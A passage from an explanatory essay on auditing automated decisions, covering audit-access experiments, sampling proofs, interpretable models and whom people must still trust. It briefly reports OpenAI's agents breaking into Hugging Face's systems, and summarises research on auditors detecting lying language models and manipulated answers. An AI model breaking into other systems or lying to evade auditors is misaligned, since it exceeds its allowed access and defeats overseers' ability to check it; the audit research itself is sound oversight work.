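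The formula assumes that the bank can build a model with any pattern of decisions. When Verma and colleagues tried this with logistic regression and neural networks, the gaps were smaller than the formula allows, and checking more cases reduced them but didn't eliminate them. A commitment would deal with this problem more thoroughly, because if the bank had to prove that each decision came from the audited model, it couldn't replace that model without anyone noticing.

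### How much access an audit needs

Companies often resist giving auditors access to the inside of their models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what auditors gain from that access. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each one's size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of the audited model it could see.

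Extra queries helped the auditors estimate the gap between two groups more than seeing inside the model did. With reasonably large auditing networks, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. This supports Bordt and colleagues' view that an examiner can learn a lot about fairness from a model's decisions alone.

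In the test of detecting dishonest answers, the company sometimes reported the model's answer to another, similar case. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance, however many queries it made. It scored 0.5, where 1 means always rating a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. Seeing the model's raw scores and internal layers raised this to about 0.7 on average. The audited models were small classifiers with five inputs, so the exact figures may not apply to a bank's model. But an auditor who doesn't trust the company has a stronger case for seeing the model's internals than one who only wants to measure a gap.

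Goyal and colleagues also tested whether auditors could tell when language models were lying. With one internal layer and 3,000 transcripts, the auditors scored 0.98 on the kind of lie they had trained on. On new kinds of lies, even auditors with full access averaged 0.67. An auditor couldn't yet rely on this method to check a model's explanations of itself, which can also be wrong without being lies.

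Auditors often get far less access than these experiments gave them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the only outside investigators were three researchers who worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

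*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes protocols in which a company does most of the testing of its own model and auditors check a small part of it. Suppose a company reports results for 10,000 random cases chosen by the auditor, and overstates its accuracy by one percentage point. At least 1% of the reported results must then be false, so an auditor who rechecks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding one. This could save auditors a lot of work when experts have to judge each answer by hand, and several auditors could use the same results from the company. But the protocols assume that the company doesn't change the model during the audit, and that auditors can query the real one.

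### Models that people can read

Rudin proposes replacing black boxes in high-stakes decisions with models simple enough for people to read. One example predicts that someone will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or have more than three earlier offences at any age. Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. Because the rules are readable, anyone can see that the first one treats men and women differently and object to it.

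A readable model helps the people it scores only if its owner publishes it. The toy bank's formula fits on one line, but it is a black box to an applicant who has never seen it. If the bank published it, she could calculate her score of 2, see that postcodes count, and work out what anyone else would score. She wouldn't need a separate explanation. If the bank then refused somebody with a score of 4, that person could show that the bank had broken its own rule. Lenders object that publication would reveal trade secrets and help people game the system.

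Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models are less accurate than black boxes. Rudin argues that they are often just as accurate when the data come in tables with meaningful inputs, as in lending and bail. In Bordt and colleagues' diabetes example, the linear model was three percentage points less accurate than the random forest, which would mean 3,000 more wrong predictions per 100,000 patients. Bordt and colleagues think that banning black boxes could hold back innovation, although they see no other solution for anyone unwilling to give the provider any discretion. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this in an adversarial setting.

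The difficulty is greater for language models because, as *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* points out, nobody can replace one with a decision tree. The paper proposes using a language model to extract facts from the documents and a Bayesian network, a diagram of facts and the probabilities that connect them, to make the decision. Experts write the network in advance. In the paper's example of a claim for benefits, the network always considers employment, income, residency and past contributions. The claimant could see how each fact affected the result and challenge any fact.

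The paper describes the step from text to facts as an unsolved problem. If the language model misreads a payslip, the network will reason correctly from the wrong income. The claimant could spot that mistake because she knows her own income, whereas she could not spot an error inside a neural network. The design is still a proposal, and the paper gives no experimental results for it.

### Whom people must still trust

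Each remedy replaces some of the trust that people would otherwise have to place in the provider, but leaves them relying on someone.

| Remedy | What people can check | Whom they must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proven LIME explanation | That it matches the committed model | Whoever judged the model fair and chose LIME and its settings |
| Full proof of a language model's answer | That the model wrote it | Whoever judged the model's explanations accurate |
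| Proof by random samples | That the provider did most of the work correctly | The provider, for the rest |
| Ordinary audit | The auditor's published results | The auditor, and the provider to treat auditors like customers |
| Audit with hidden queries | The auditor's published results | The auditor, and the provider not to alter answers throughout the larger set or change the model later |
| Published readable model | The score, given the data | Whoever keeps the records |

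Proofs also depend on the people who build the proof system. The kind of commitment that Yadav and colleagues used requires a secret number to set up. Its creators must then destroy the number, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Usually many people create the number together, and it is enough for one of them to destroy their share. Solberg's system needs no such secret. With either system, the applicant needs a program to check the proof. A program from the bank could be written to approve anything the bank sends her, so she would do better to get one from a regulator or a consumer group.
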